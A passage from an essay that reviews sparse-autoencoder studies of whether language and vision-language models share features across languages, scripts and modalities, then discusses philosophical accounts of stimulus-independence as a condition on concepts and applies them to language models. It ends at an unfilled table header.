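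The evidence of sensitivity was less systematic but more surprising. The feature responded to the bridge's name in several languages, including Japanese, Greek and Russian. It also responded to photos of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. The steering experiment described earlier did not show that a photo of the bridge affects Claude's answers through this feature. Showing that would require swapping the feature's activation between a photo and a text.

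### Grammar in 23 languages

The evidence is more systematic for grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya 23 8B, built for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the property from the model's middle-layer activations. They then estimated how much each autoencoder feature affected each probe's output and listed the 32 features with the most effect.

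For the same property in different languages, these lists overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For lists of 32 features, that means about 21 in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages that have grammatical gender. Lists for different properties overlapped by only 13.9% on average, so the same few features were not influencing every probe. The overlap rose to 40.6% for singular number and masculine gender, which many languages mark with a single word or ending.

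Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages, and the probes' average performance on Llama 3 fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. A fairly small set of features shared by many languages therefore carried most of the information the probes used.

The probes are not part of Llama, so Brinkmann and colleagues also fixed the activation of one shared feature at a time while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to turn a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, for example, and it rarely altered other grammatical properties. This is some of the best evidence of a shared causal role. But the researchers had to tune the strength of the activation for each property and language,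 often beyond the feature's normal range, and some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on what the model wrote.

The autoencoders could have made the overlap look larger than it is, because they were also trained mostly on English. An autoencoder with few features for Turkish may have to represent Turkish with features it learned from English. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders also reconstructed activations from other languages well, which makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

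Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, avoided the problem by controlling the languages themselves. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one further model with no English at all. To find features they used cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that approximate what the multi-layer perceptrons compute, and they sampled the five languages equally when training them. They scored each feature by the entropy of its activations:

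H = −Σ p_l log p_l

Here p_l is the proportion of the feature's activations that come from language l, and dividing by log 5 puts the score between 0 and 1. The score is 0 for a feature active in only one language, 0.43 for one active equally often in two, and 1 for one active equally often in all five.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again near the output. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so the shared features in the middle can't just be a translation into English. The late layers contained features for particular languages. Harrasse and colleagues could make the model continue in another language by changing a few of these features. Models with only 4 layers did not have the same pattern of scores.

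A feature needs only to be active equally often in every language to get a high score, so a feature for full stops would score highly. Tracing individual prompts is therefore more informative than the average score. Harrasse and colleagues traced how features influence one another on prompts such as a list of seasons with the last word missing, and found clusters of multilingual features in the middle of the path from prompt to answer.

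### Eyes in prose, in ASCII art and in code

Some features respond both to a thing's name and to a drawing of it, in a model that receives the drawing as text. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) gave Claude Haiku 3.5 a smiley face as ASCII art, which is made of keyboard characters, and as SVG, a code that lists a drawing's shapes with their positions, sizes and colours. They first deleted any comments that could identify the face's parts. One feature responded to the eyes in both versions and to descriptions of eyes in several languages. Anthropic published the work as preliminary, and it gives examples without counting such features, so it can't show how common they are.

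An "@" in ASCII art, a circle command in SVG and the word "eye" have no characters in common that could explain the match. The feature's activation also depended on context. An "@" activated it when placed below the top of a head, but not on its own. In the SVG code, the response disappeared when the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the code for the face. Since the same characters activated the feature in one place but not in another, it was responding to their role in the picture.

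Its specificity was weaker. In a drawing of a dog, the ears and nose partly activated the eye feature. When the researchers moved the curves of the mouth elsewhere in the code, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar, which is an error if the feature's function is to track mouths.

Tarng and colleagues also steered a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it drew a face in SVG. They chose features that were active on ordinary sentences about smiles, cats and so on. Pushing a smile feature down turned the smile into a straight mouth and then into a frown, and the same feature produced a frown in ASCII art. Pushing a cat feature up added ears and whiskers. Features found in prose could therefore change a drawing. However, features that make a word such as "smile" more likely in the output steered better than features that respond to smiles in the input. The features shown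 to recognise things across forms are thus largely different from those shown to control output across forms.

### Two directions for one concept

CLIP's two networks make it possible to ask whether a photo and a caption about the same thing share a direction, and in 2026 the answer turned out to be "only partly". Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, describe the embedding x of an image and the embedding y of its caption as two sums:

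x = Σ z_i φ_i  and  y = Σ z_i ψ_i

The number z_i is the strength of concept i, and it is the same in both sums because the image and the caption are about the same things. The concept's direction is φ_i in images and ψ_i in text. Earlier methods for aligning images and text assumed that φ_i and ψ_i are identical. Lee and colleagues dropped that assumption and measured the difference between the two directions.

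For CLIP and three similar models, researchers trained one autoencoder on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings. They then paired image features with caption features whose activations rose and fell together across matching images and captions, and measured the cosine distance between the paired directions, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles. The distances did not cluster near 0, even for the pairs whose activations matched most closely. The result did not depend on this way of pairing features. For 65 kinds of object that people had labelled in the images, the average distance was 0.511.

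Some of that distance could come from the autoencoders, since retraining alone changes the directions. Lee and colleagues therefore retrained each autoencoder from a different random start. Paired directions were on average 0.168 apart between two image autoencoders and 0.170 apart between two text autoencoders (both about 34 degrees), but 0.560 apart between images and text (about 64 degrees).

That is good evidence that the directions differ, but it doesn't show that they are unrelated. Two random directions in a space this large would be close to 1 apart, whereas the distance between image and text was only 0.27 for the 5% of features that were most stable under retraining. CLIP is also a difficult test of convergence, because its image and text embeddings come from separate networks that are joined only at the end.

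Training a single dictionary on both images and text can make this difference hard to see. Suppose the direction for baseball is (1, 0) in images and (0.6, 0.8) in text. Their cosine distance is 0.4, close to the 0.42 that Lee and colleagues measured for a real pair of baseball features. If the baseball feature has strength 10 in both, the activation is (10, 0) for the image and (6, 8) for the text. A dictionary with room for both directions can have a separate entry for each and reconstruct both activations exactly.

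When a dictionary is short of entries, the best choice is a single direction halfway between the image and text directions, about (0.89, 0.45). The entry's reading is then 8.9 for both the image and the text, and the dictionary reconstructs both as (8, 4). A researcher who examines only the entry sees what looks like a perfect multimodal baseball feature. The reconstruction errors, (2, −4) for the image and (−2, 4) for the text, indicate that there are two vehicles. A later layer could respond to that difference and so treat the two inputs differently, even though the entry's reading is the same.

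Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this for features that are rarely active. An autoencoder with enough entries minimises its error by keeping the two directions apart. If it has too few, it has to merge some directions, and it tends to merge those that are close together, whether or not they represent the same concept. A strong enough training term that rewards matching activations across modalities also merges the directions, but makes the reconstruction worse.

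Even when a dictionary is trained only on text, its entries can respond to images that the network represents along a different direction. For example, an entry that points exactly along the text direction for baseball, (0.6, 0.8), has a reading of 6 on the image (10, 0). So Claude's bridge feature could respond to photos of the bridge even if the network represented them along a somewhat different direction from text about it. The same doubt applies to overlap between languages.

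Counts of multimodal features also depend heavily on how researchers compare labels. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) examined the first 5,000 entries in a dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. A larger model described the five images and the five texts that activated each entry most, and an entry counted as multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough. The count was 223 at a similarity threshold of 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9.

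Even a feature with a matching description can be messy. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) gives the example of a dictionary entry for park benches that is also active on grass. In Qwen2.5-VL, another model for images and text, the image regions that activated an entry were much less coherent than the texts, with average scores of 0.492 and 0.869 in one layer. When Liao and colleagues trained the dictionary to respect object boundaries, without changing Qwen itself, the proportion of entries with consistent descriptions in both modalities rose by 4.3% in another layer.

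### Retraining the dictionary

The same problem arises within a single modality. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting values. They matched the features of two runs as closely as possible, and counted a pair as the same feature if the two detecting directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two directions for writing the feature back did too.

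By that standard, two runs on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. The 30% mentioned earlier was for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 entries. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any other. Some of these had a clear meaning, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The overlap also depends on the method. It was lower with larger dictionaries and higher with an older type of autoencoder, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had found agreement above 90%.

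Evidence of convergence across languages depends on where an autoencoder draws the boundaries between features. One training run might produce a single dictionary entry for plurals in French and German, while another might split the same region of activation space into a separate entry for each language. The model would be the same, but a researcher would infer one vehicle for plurals from the first dictionary and two from the second. *From Found to Designed* concludes more generally that methods which look for concepts after training give the weakest guarantee that the concepts are really there.

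*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports results from 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. Most features came back in either nearly every run or almost none, and the average feature came back in about 75% of the other runs. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features contained the word "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the stable ones. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles and broad groups of meanings.

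That is encouraging for claims about sharing across languages, because a feature tied to a string of letters is unlikely to converge. Any particular shared feature still needs checking against a retrained dictionary, and so does any claim that two directions differ. The comparison by Lee and colleagues is a good model because it shows how much two directions can differ because of retraining alone.

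### One language in two scripts

Translations never match perfectly in meaning, so comparing two languages varies the meaning as well as the form of the text. Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because its speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple rule converts one into the other. For example, "dobar dan" (good day) becomes "добар дан". In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) tested five Gemma models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, whose tokenizer has no tokens in common for the two versions. Karne compared the features active at the last token for 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. The overlap is again the number of features active for both sentences divided by the number active for either.

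| Sentences compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, one script | 0.54 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, two scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, two scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

Changing the alphabet therefore altered the active features slightly less than changing the wording did. About half of the 0.58 overlap would be there even between unrelated sentences. In the smallest model, the same sentence in two scripts had an overlap of 0.50, only a little above the 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the largest, the figures were 0.65 and about 0.21, so its shared features were much more specific to the sentence's content. Karne did not test whether the shared features affected the models' output.

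Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They looked for neurons and autoencoder features that are active mainly for one language, in Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They then converted languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin letters and repeated the search. In the smallest Llama model, the units they found for the romanised text generally had an overlap below 0.3 with those for the original script, and almost none with those for English. Scrambling the word order changed the units less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the units for scrambled text often had an overlap above 0.7 with those for normal text.

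The two results are compatible because the studies counted different features. Karne counted every active feature. Verma and colleagues kept only units selective for a language, which excludes any feature that responds to bridges or plurals in all languages alike. A model can have one feature for bridges and separate features that mark a text as Hindi in its usual script or Hindi in Latin letters. The results do show that a model's features for "this is Hindi" mostly track the script rather than the language, so features for this kind of content fail to converge. The larger models could translate romanised text fairly well, so a simple inability to process it does not explain the failure.

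Serbian is also an unusually favourable test case, because both of its scripts are in everyday use. Hindi converted into Latin letters by a program, sometimes with accents that few people would type, is probably much rarer in training data.

Verma and colleagues also tried a crude swap between languages. In the smallest Llama model, they took neurons selected for both the original and the romanised text and replaced their activations with the averages from another language. They then measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Putting Hindi averages into English multiplied perplexity by 0.95, and putting English averages into Hindi multiplied it by 1.05. For neurons selected only for the original script, the same swaps multiplied it by 1.50 and 0.31. In the last case the model had switched to writing English, so the lower perplexity was not an improvement.

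Replacing randomly chosen neurons had about as little effect as replacing the first group, with ratios of 0.99 and 0.98, so the small effect doesn't establish that the first group is interchangeable between languages. The two values may be equivalent, or the neurons may not matter much. An average over many sentences also contains little information about the content of any one of them.

### Swapping features between languages

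A better swap takes the value from one text and puts it into a text with the same content in another language. Dumas and colleagues (2024), cited by Brinkmann and colleagues, found that a concept such as "car" could be transferred between languages this way. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tried it on longer reasoning in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave five small models school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202 per model.

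Their autoencoders allowed 128 features to be active at a time. The proportion of these that were active in both of two languages was 87–96% in Gemma 3 4B but only 4–6% in Llama 3.2 3B. In two Qwen models, it rose from under 16% in the earliest layers tested to more than 50% in the last. The models have similar numbers of parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. The low figure for Llama doesn't contradict the overlap that Brinkmann and colleagues found in a larger Llama model, because they compared only the features that matter most for a single grammatical property, not all active features.

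For the swap, Bogdanov and Huang took the features that were active in both languages and replaced their values in one text with their values in the other. They measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the next token at the end of its reasoning. As controls, they used values from a different problem, and values from the same problem scrambled among the features. If the shared features carry information about the problem, the unscrambled values from the same problem should disturb the probabilities least. The table gives the disturbance per swapped feature, multiplied by 1,000, for four of the seven layers where they ran the swap.

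| Model and layer | Same problem, other language | Different problem | Scrambled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, layer 29 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 17 | 14.4 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 21 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 64.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, layer 3 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

In Qwen and Llama, the right values caused the least disturbance, though not by a large margin. Gemma had by far the most sharing, and scrambling the values was about seven times as disruptive as the ordinary swap, so the features clearly mattered. But values from a different problem did no more damage than values from the same one. The shared features at that layer seem to have carried information about something the texts had in common regardless of the problem.

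The swaps also changed the most likely next token in 18–63% of cases in Gemma and 13–38% in Qwen3 4B, depending on the layer. Some of these changes are expected, because the researchers aligned the texts by counting back from the end of the reasoning, and two texts at the same distance from the end may be at different steps.

Bogdanov and Huang then trained a second set of autoencoders, rewarded for giving the same problem similar features in every language. This made the features more similar across languages in nearly every layer of every model. It also made swaps less disruptive in all 25 layers tested in Qwen, but more disruptive in all 16 tested in Gemma. Similar activation patterns are therefore a poor guide to whether two values are interchangeable in a network.

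Of nine of the most consistently shared features, six responded to punctuation where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, such as the full stop after "should be 29". One responded to the word that introduces the answer, such as "ist" in German and "es" in Spanish, and the other two marked the start of a step or a change of format. The search favoured features of this kind because it looked only at features active on the last token of the reasoning, so it can't show that the models lack shared features for quantities or arithmetic.

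A feature can score high for convergence by responding to a number followed by a full stop. This looks almost the same in most of the six languages, so responding to it requires little generalization across forms. The feature for the introducing word is stronger evidence of convergence, since "ist" and "es" are spelled differently and the Chinese equivalent was a colon. But that feature marks a stage in the text, and the test gives no evidence that it represents what the problem is about.

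## Stimulus-independence as a condition on concepts

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the input contained the thing a feature represents, its name or a picture of it. Claude's bridge feature, for example, responded to text about the bridge and to photos of it. Such experiments don't show whether the network can use a feature when the input doesn't contain, name or depict that thing.

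Some philosophers think concepts differ from simpler representations in their stimulus-independence, the ability to be used without a current stimulus triggering them. In *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, Quilty-Dunn (2020) argues against making this a requirement. He describes it as the view that a creature has concepts only if it can use them "independently of what their transducers are doing at the moment". Transducers are the parts of a sense organ that turn light, sound or pressure into nerve signals.

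### Camp's middle position

Elisabeth Camp arrived at the condition by looking for a middle way between two traditions. Minimalists require only that a creature can systematically recombine its cognitive abilities. Others require much more. Donald Davidson, for example, held that having a belief requires understanding that beliefs can be false, and that only creatures with a language can understand this. On his view, a dog that barks up the wrong tree has no beliefs about the tree, because it can't think of itself as mistaken.

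Camp argues that having concepts requires neither language nor reflection on error. An animal can correct a mistake without thinking about its own beliefs. A dog may dig for a bone in one corner of the garden, find nothing and try another corner. To respond sensibly to this evidence, it only has to represent the garden and the bone. People, too, usually use concepts without reflecting on whether their beliefs are true.

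But Camp agrees with the more demanding tradition that thinking is something a thinker actively does. Kant called this the "spontaneity" of thought, and Quilty-Dunn attributes much of the appeal of stimulus-independence to it. Camp calls creatures whose representations occur only when their surroundings produce them "passive reactors, at the mercy of their environments", and denies that they have concepts, however freely their representations recombine. She defines concepts as abilities to represent things in thought, which a creature must be able to recombine systematically in an "actively self-generated, stimulus-independent way".

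The argument for stimulus-independence depends on what concepts are for. People use concepts to plan, to wonder and to work out what would follow if something were true. A representation that occurred only in response to a stimulus would be useless for most of this. But the inference from what concepts are for to what they are is open to challenge, and Quilty-Dunn rejects it.

### Absent things and present triggers

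Under Camp's condition, a creature must be able to represent what is absent, and present triggers must not determine what it thinks, even when it is thinking about something in front of it.

Weiskopf (2020), in *The architecture of higher thought*, describes almost the same pair under the name "causal autonomy". People can think about a banana cream pie when there is no pie nearby, and about unicorns and perfect circles, which nobody could encounter. Someone looking at a cat can think about the cat or about something else, and can think of the cat as different from how it looks.

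A honeybee could have the first kind of freedom without the second. A worker in a dark hive follows another bee's dance and then flies to flowers it has never visited. If the worker's internal state represents those flowers, it represents something absent. But if the same dance always produced the same state and flight, the dance would fix what the bee represented. An animal could also have the second kind without the first, if it could represent a stick only while looking at it but could represent it as a perch or as a tool, depending on what it needed.

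A thought can also be independent of the stimulus without being under the thinker's control. Weiskopf's example is mind-wandering, in which a person's associations, memories and needs determine the course of their thoughts whatever they are perceiving. He counts this as an uncontrolled form of autonomy. In the controlled form, a person thinks about quadratic equations instead of pie because they want to. Camp's phrase "actively self-generated" fits the controlled form better. If mind-wandering satisfies the condition, the condition is only about where thoughts come from, but if control is necessary, a creature must also be able to direct its thoughts towards its goals.

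Thinking about absent things creates a problem for a creature that it wouldn't have if it only reacted to what is present. Weiskopf points out that a creature that imagines a scenario must somehow register that the scenario is not real, or it would act as if it were. CLIP had a similar difficulty with the apple labelled "iPod", where it had to tell a thing from its name.

### Recombination without freedom, and freedom without recombination

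Suppose the dog in the argument for minimalism can represent Bella and the other two dogs only while each is in front of it, so it can't represent any of them on the way home. Its abilities are as systematic as before, but its surroundings determine when it uses them, so Camp would call it a passive reactor.

The dog would show some stimulus-independence if it took a longer route home to avoid the yard where Bella usually lies. Even then, an observer would have to rule out that the smell of the street had triggered fear. The evidence would be better if the dog changed its route at a place with no connection to Bella, and only on days when she was likely to be in the yard.

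The long-tailed hummingbird is nearly the opposite case. Beck's *Between Perception and Thought* describes how it often flies more than half a kilometre to feed. Flowers refill with nectar after a visit, so a bird that returns too early finds nothing, and one that returns too late may find that a competitor got there first. To time its visits well, the bird needs to multiply the rate at which a flower refills by the time since it was last emptied. Suppose one flower refills at 2 units an hour and was emptied three hours ago, and another refills at 5 units an hour and was emptied one hour ago. The first now holds 6 units and the second 5, so the first is the better choice, although it refills more slowly.

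In experiments with artificial flowers, hummingbirds timed their visits in this way. The flowers are too far away to see, so the bird can't be perceiving the nectar. But Beck argues that it needs only rough representations of quantities to do the calculation, and nothing with the structure of a sentence. It might be unable to use those quantities for anything except foraging. The bird would then have representations that are independent of the current stimulus but combine in few ways.

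For this reason, Weiskopf treats free recombination and causal autonomy as independent of each other. He adds a third property, abstraction, which is the ability to classify things in ways that perception can't. For example, people can learn that a caterpillar and a butterfly are the same animal, and that jadeite and nephrite are different minerals although they look alike. Human concepts have all three properties. Since each comes in degrees, he expects some creatures to be marginal cases.

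Camp thinks that animals without language can get some stimulus-independence from instrumental reasoning, which is choosing an action as a means to a goal. Suppose a chimpanzee sees a nut out of reach and goes behind a rock to fetch a stick. The nut is visible, but the chimpanzee's goal, having the nut in its hand, is a state that doesn't exist yet. The stick was also out of sight when the chimpanzee set off. A chimpanzee that had just eaten might see the same nut and do nothing, so seeing the nut doesn't by itself determine what the chimpanzee does.

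This gives the chimpanzee only part of what people have. Its reasoning may be limited to current needs and nearby objects, whereas Weiskopf notes that planning for winter requires an animal to disengage from its present concerns. Fetching the stick could also be a habit, if sticks have always been behind that rock and always helped it get nuts. Success with an unfamiliar tool in an unfamiliar place would be better evidence that the chimpanzee had represented the goal and the means to it.

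### Related conditions in Prinz, Burge and Beck

Jesse Prinz needs a condition like Camp's because he thinks concepts are the same kind of representation as perceptions. His 2002 book *Furnishing the Mind* defends a modern version of the empiricist view that all human concepts are copies of perceptual representations or combinations of such copies. A critical notice with the same title, *Furnishing the Mind* (2006), explains that he identifies concepts with perceptually derived representations that people can call up in working memory to stand for a category. In his view, when people think about a fish, they enter roughly the state they would be in if they saw one.

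On Prinz's theory, seeing and thinking use representations in the same format, so format can't determine whether a representation is a concept. The difference between concepts and other representations has to lie in what can activate them. According to Weiskopf, Prinz requires concepts to be under "endogenous or organismic control", which means that the creature itself can activate them. Prinz's theory would lead one to expect a network to use the same feature both to recognise bridges in a photo and to reason about absent bridges, so this reuse would be no objection to calling the feature a concept.

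Tyler Burge's condition concerns the role a representation can play in a thought. In his view, a perception has the structure of a noun phrase such as "that F", in which F helps to pick out a particular thing. In Quilty-Dunn's example, "That table is brown", the word "table" helps to identify the object, while "brown" describes the object once it is identified. Burge calls this second role pure predication. According to a review of his book *Origins of Objectivity*, he holds that part of being a concept is being usable by a thinker in this way, free of any particular context. Perceptual representations don't have to meet that requirement.

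Inference is the standard example of pure predication. Someone who thinks "if that table is brown, it isn't mine" uses the concept of brown without attributing the colour to anything. A creature that can do this can use the concept when nothing brown is present, so Burge's condition leads to a form of stimulus-independence.

Burge's position also weakens the argument from convergence. In *Reply to Block* (2014), he holds that even ordinary perception can represent one property under a wide range of stimulation, as when a plate looks round from many angles. Some representations are not tied to any one sense, such as the mental maps that animals use for navigation. Burge classifies these maps as cognitive but pre-conceptual, because their elements only identify things in a "that F" way. A feature that responds to a word, a photo and a drawing could therefore be no more conceptual than such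 a map. An animal can also consult a map of somewhere it can't currently see, so in his view representing absent things isn't enough for concepts either.

Burge has argued that animals of several species make deductive inferences and so have propositional thought. Aguilera (2018), in *Why the Content of Animal Thought cannot be Propositional*, objects that being able to draw inferences doesn't guarantee having propositional thought. The predicates in propositional thought may involve quantifiers, such as "all" and "some", which animals' thoughts may lack. If so, a creature could reason well and still fail Burge's test.

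Beck uses stimulus-dependence to answer a different question, where perception ends and cognition begins. He proposed in 2018 that perception needs present stimulation to sustain it. Seeing stops when light no longer reaches the retina, but remembering and imagining can continue in the dark. This border isn't meant to separate concepts from everything else. The hummingbird's estimate of distant nectar is on the cognitive side, but Beck doubts that it involves concepts. He recognises another, higher border between propositional thought and everything below it.

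Passing Beck's test would therefore show only that a network feature wasn't purely perceptual, and it may not show even that. In *Border Disputes*, a review of the debate, Clarke and Beck (2023) report Burge's objection that the test wrongly counts very short visual memories as cognitive. The visual system retains a good deal of information about a stimulus for up to half a second after the stimulus disappears. Nothing outside sustains that state, so it passes the test. Clarke and Beck suggest either allowing a short delay before a state counts as independent, if there is a principled way to choose its length, or accepting that such memories are neither perception nor cognition.

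### The problem of "that is red"

Perception-based demonstrative thoughts seem to be a counterexample to the claim that all cognition is independent of stimuli. When someone looks at a tomato and thinks "that is red", what "that" refers to depends on what they are seeing, but this is still a thought, and it uses the concept of red.

Beck originally fixed this problem by requiring every element of a perceptual state to depend on the stimulus. In the thought "that is red", the element "that" depends on the tomato, but the concept of red doesn't, because the same person can use it to think about a car they sold last year. The thought as a whole therefore counts as cognitive.

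Quilty-Dunn argues that this leads to a dilemma. If every element of a perception must depend on the stimulus, and concepts do not, then no perception can contain a concept, which settles by definition what ought to be an empirical question. The alternative is to distinguish states from processes, so that a concept is a stimulus-independent state that a stimulus-dependent process can use. Perception could then contain concepts, but "that is red" would again count as perception, because the process that produces it depends on the stimulus, and so it would still be a counterexample.

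Quilty-Dunn has evidence in mind when he calls the question empirical. In an experiment by Gordon and Irwin that Clarke and Beck describe, people saw two objects on a screen, one labelled "apple" and the other "bread". The words disappeared and the objects moved. A picture then appeared on one of the objects, and people had to say whether it matched either word. They answered faster when a picture of an apple appeared on the object that had been labelled "apple" than on the other object. People's record of each moving object apparently included a category that applied to both the word and the picture. Quilty-Dunn thinks such records are perceptual and contain concepts, but other philosophers deny that they are perceptual.

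The experiment is a human example of convergence, and it shows why convergence can't settle the present question. The word and the picture access the same category, but the record belongs to an object that the person is watching, so the result doesn't show whether they could use the category with nothing on the screen.

Beck replies that he deliberately excluded concepts from perception because he thought the evidence supported this. He also distinguishes what starts a state from what maintains it. Someone who sees Times Square and forms a judgement about it can close their eyes and keep the judgement in mind. The stimulus started the judgement but isn't needed to maintain it. This distinction handles many judgements based on perception, but it is less convincing for a thought about "that fly", which a person may lose as soon as they stop watching the fly.

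Beck has since developed a different view with Casey O'Callaghan. As O'Callaghan summarises it in *An adverbialist approach to the perception-cognition distinction*, the view classifies psychological capacities by how they are exercised. Perception includes the capacities that can be exercised in a stimulus-dependent way, and cognition includes those that can be exercised in a stimulus-independent way. Some capacities belong to both. For example, a person can use the same capacity to see a couch going through a doorway and to imagine it doing so.

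On this proposal, people can exercise the concept of red perceptually when they look at a tomato and cognitively when they choose paint for a kitchen. The proposal avoids the first half of Quilty-Dunn's dilemma because it allows vision to use concepts. The thought "that is red" is no longer a counterexample either, because a cognitive capacity can be exercised in a way that depends on the stimulus. However, finding that perception uses a capacity no longer shows that the capacity isn't cognitive.

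Demonstrative thought is not a serious problem for Camp, because her condition is about what a creature can do with a representation. Someone who thinks "that is red" only needs to be able to use the same concept on another occasion without the stimulus. Likewise, if the bridge feature is active on a thousand texts that mention the bridge, that is not evidence for or against its stimulus-independence. The relevant cases are those where the feature is active and the text doesn't mention the bridge.

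### Human concept cells

Researchers have found such occasions in the human brain. Some people with epilepsy have electrodes implanted deep in the brain that can record single neurons. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that one of the first striking discoveries was a neuron that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Such neurons are called concept cells.

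Concept cells show convergence, because they respond to who is presented and to little of the sensory detail. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a person is probably represented by a group of cells, and a picture of them, their written name and their spoken name each activate a different part of the group. That part then activates the rest, a process called pattern completion.

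Concept cells are also active when people remember something they can't currently see. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, participants had to recall the items of a picture story in order. The correct item appeared on the screen only after each attempt. During the five seconds before it appeared, concept cells in the hippocampus and the amygdala fired more when the person was trying to recall the cell's preferred item than when they were trying to recall a different one. In each region, such a difference would arise by chance about 2 times in 10 million. The firing increased even before people said the item's name, so the increase can't have been a response to the sound of their own voice.

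This is good evidence of the first kind of freedom, since the cells were active while the thing itself was absent. The evidence for the second kind is weaker, because the researchers decided what people had to remember, and the previous item in the story could have served as a cue. The cells also became active again during sleep, when the senses have much less influence. But sleepers don't choose what to think about, so that activity resembles Weiskopf's mind-wandering more than deliberate thought.

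Concept cells also don't match single concepts as neatly as their name suggests. The Jennifer Aniston neuron did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt, but it did respond to Lisa Kudrow, another star of *Friends*. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* describes a neuron that responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, a star of the film *Airplane!* Pairing two pictures can lead a cell to respond to both within hours. So some of these cells may track what a person associates with a thing, rather than the thing itself.

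The neuron's silence when Brad Pitt was also in the picture is some evidence against recombination, which requires a representation to make the same contribution in new combinations. But one neuron is only a small part of a group, and the rest of the group may have been active. The recordings support convergence and activity in the absence of the stimulus much better than they support recombination. Recall is also a useful model for work on networks, because it separates the cell's activity from the presence of the thing, which a test with pictures and names does not do.

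### What is a stimulus for a language model?

A language model has no sense organs, so it is less clear what would have to be absent for it than for the patients who recalled the story. The closest equivalent to a sense organ is the step that turns each token into an embedding. Even for humans, it is not entirely clear what counts as a stimulus. *On the Boundary Between Perception and Cognition* raises the case of signals that bypass the eyes and go directly to the visual cortex, and also asks whether the dependence on a stimulus is physical, causal or of some other kind.

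Whether a language model meets the stimulus-independence condition depends greatly on what counts as the stimulus. It could be the token the model is currently processing, the whole prompt, or the prompt plus everything the model has written so far.

If the stimulus is only the current token, stimulus-independence is very easy to achieve. Suppose the prompt is "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. It", and the bridge feature is active at the word "It". That word doesn't mention a bridge, so the feature would count as independent of the stimulus. But attention may have moved the information from a few tokens earlier. The objection about short visual memories applies here too, because briefly retaining something after it has passed is very different from being able to think about it at will.

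There is also no clear fact about whether earlier tokens are in the model's memory or still present as input. When a model writes, it usually stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens and computes results only for the new one at each step, which resembles receiving one word at a time and remembering the rest. But an engineer can run the same model without storing anything, by feeding in the whole text again at every step, which resembles reading with the entire page in view. The activations are identical apart from small rounding differences, so the way the computation is organised doesn't settle the question.

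It is better to apply the condition according to its purpose. Camp wanted to know whether a creature can go beyond what its surroundings present to it. For a model answering a user, those surroundings are the whole prompt. To meet the condition, a bridge feature would have to be active when nothing in the prompt names, describes or depicts the bridge. For example, a user might write "Name a famous landmark and say what colour it is", and the feature might become active before the model writes anything.

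The model's own text is the hardest case. Once the model has written "The Golden Gate Bridge", those tokens enter the network in the same way as the user's words. If the embedding step is the model's transducer, the tokens are part of the stimulus on Quilty-Dunn's formulation, which refers only to what the transducers are doing. Camp's formulation suggests that they are not part of the stimulus, because she asks whether the activity is self-generated, and the model generated this text.

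People do something similar when they write notes. Suppose a man's memory is so poor that he can keep thinking about a bridge only if he writes "bridge" on a card and looks at it. Each of these thoughts depends on a stimulus, but he produced the stimulus in order to have the thought. It would be harsh to say that he only reacts passively, though it would also be odd to ignore the card, because he couldn't keep thinking about the bridge without it.

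The table applies the three definitions to four situations in which the bridge feature is active. It covers only the first kind of freedom, that is, whether the bridge is absent from the stimulus.

| When the bridge feature is active | Current token only | Whole prompt | Prompt and model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
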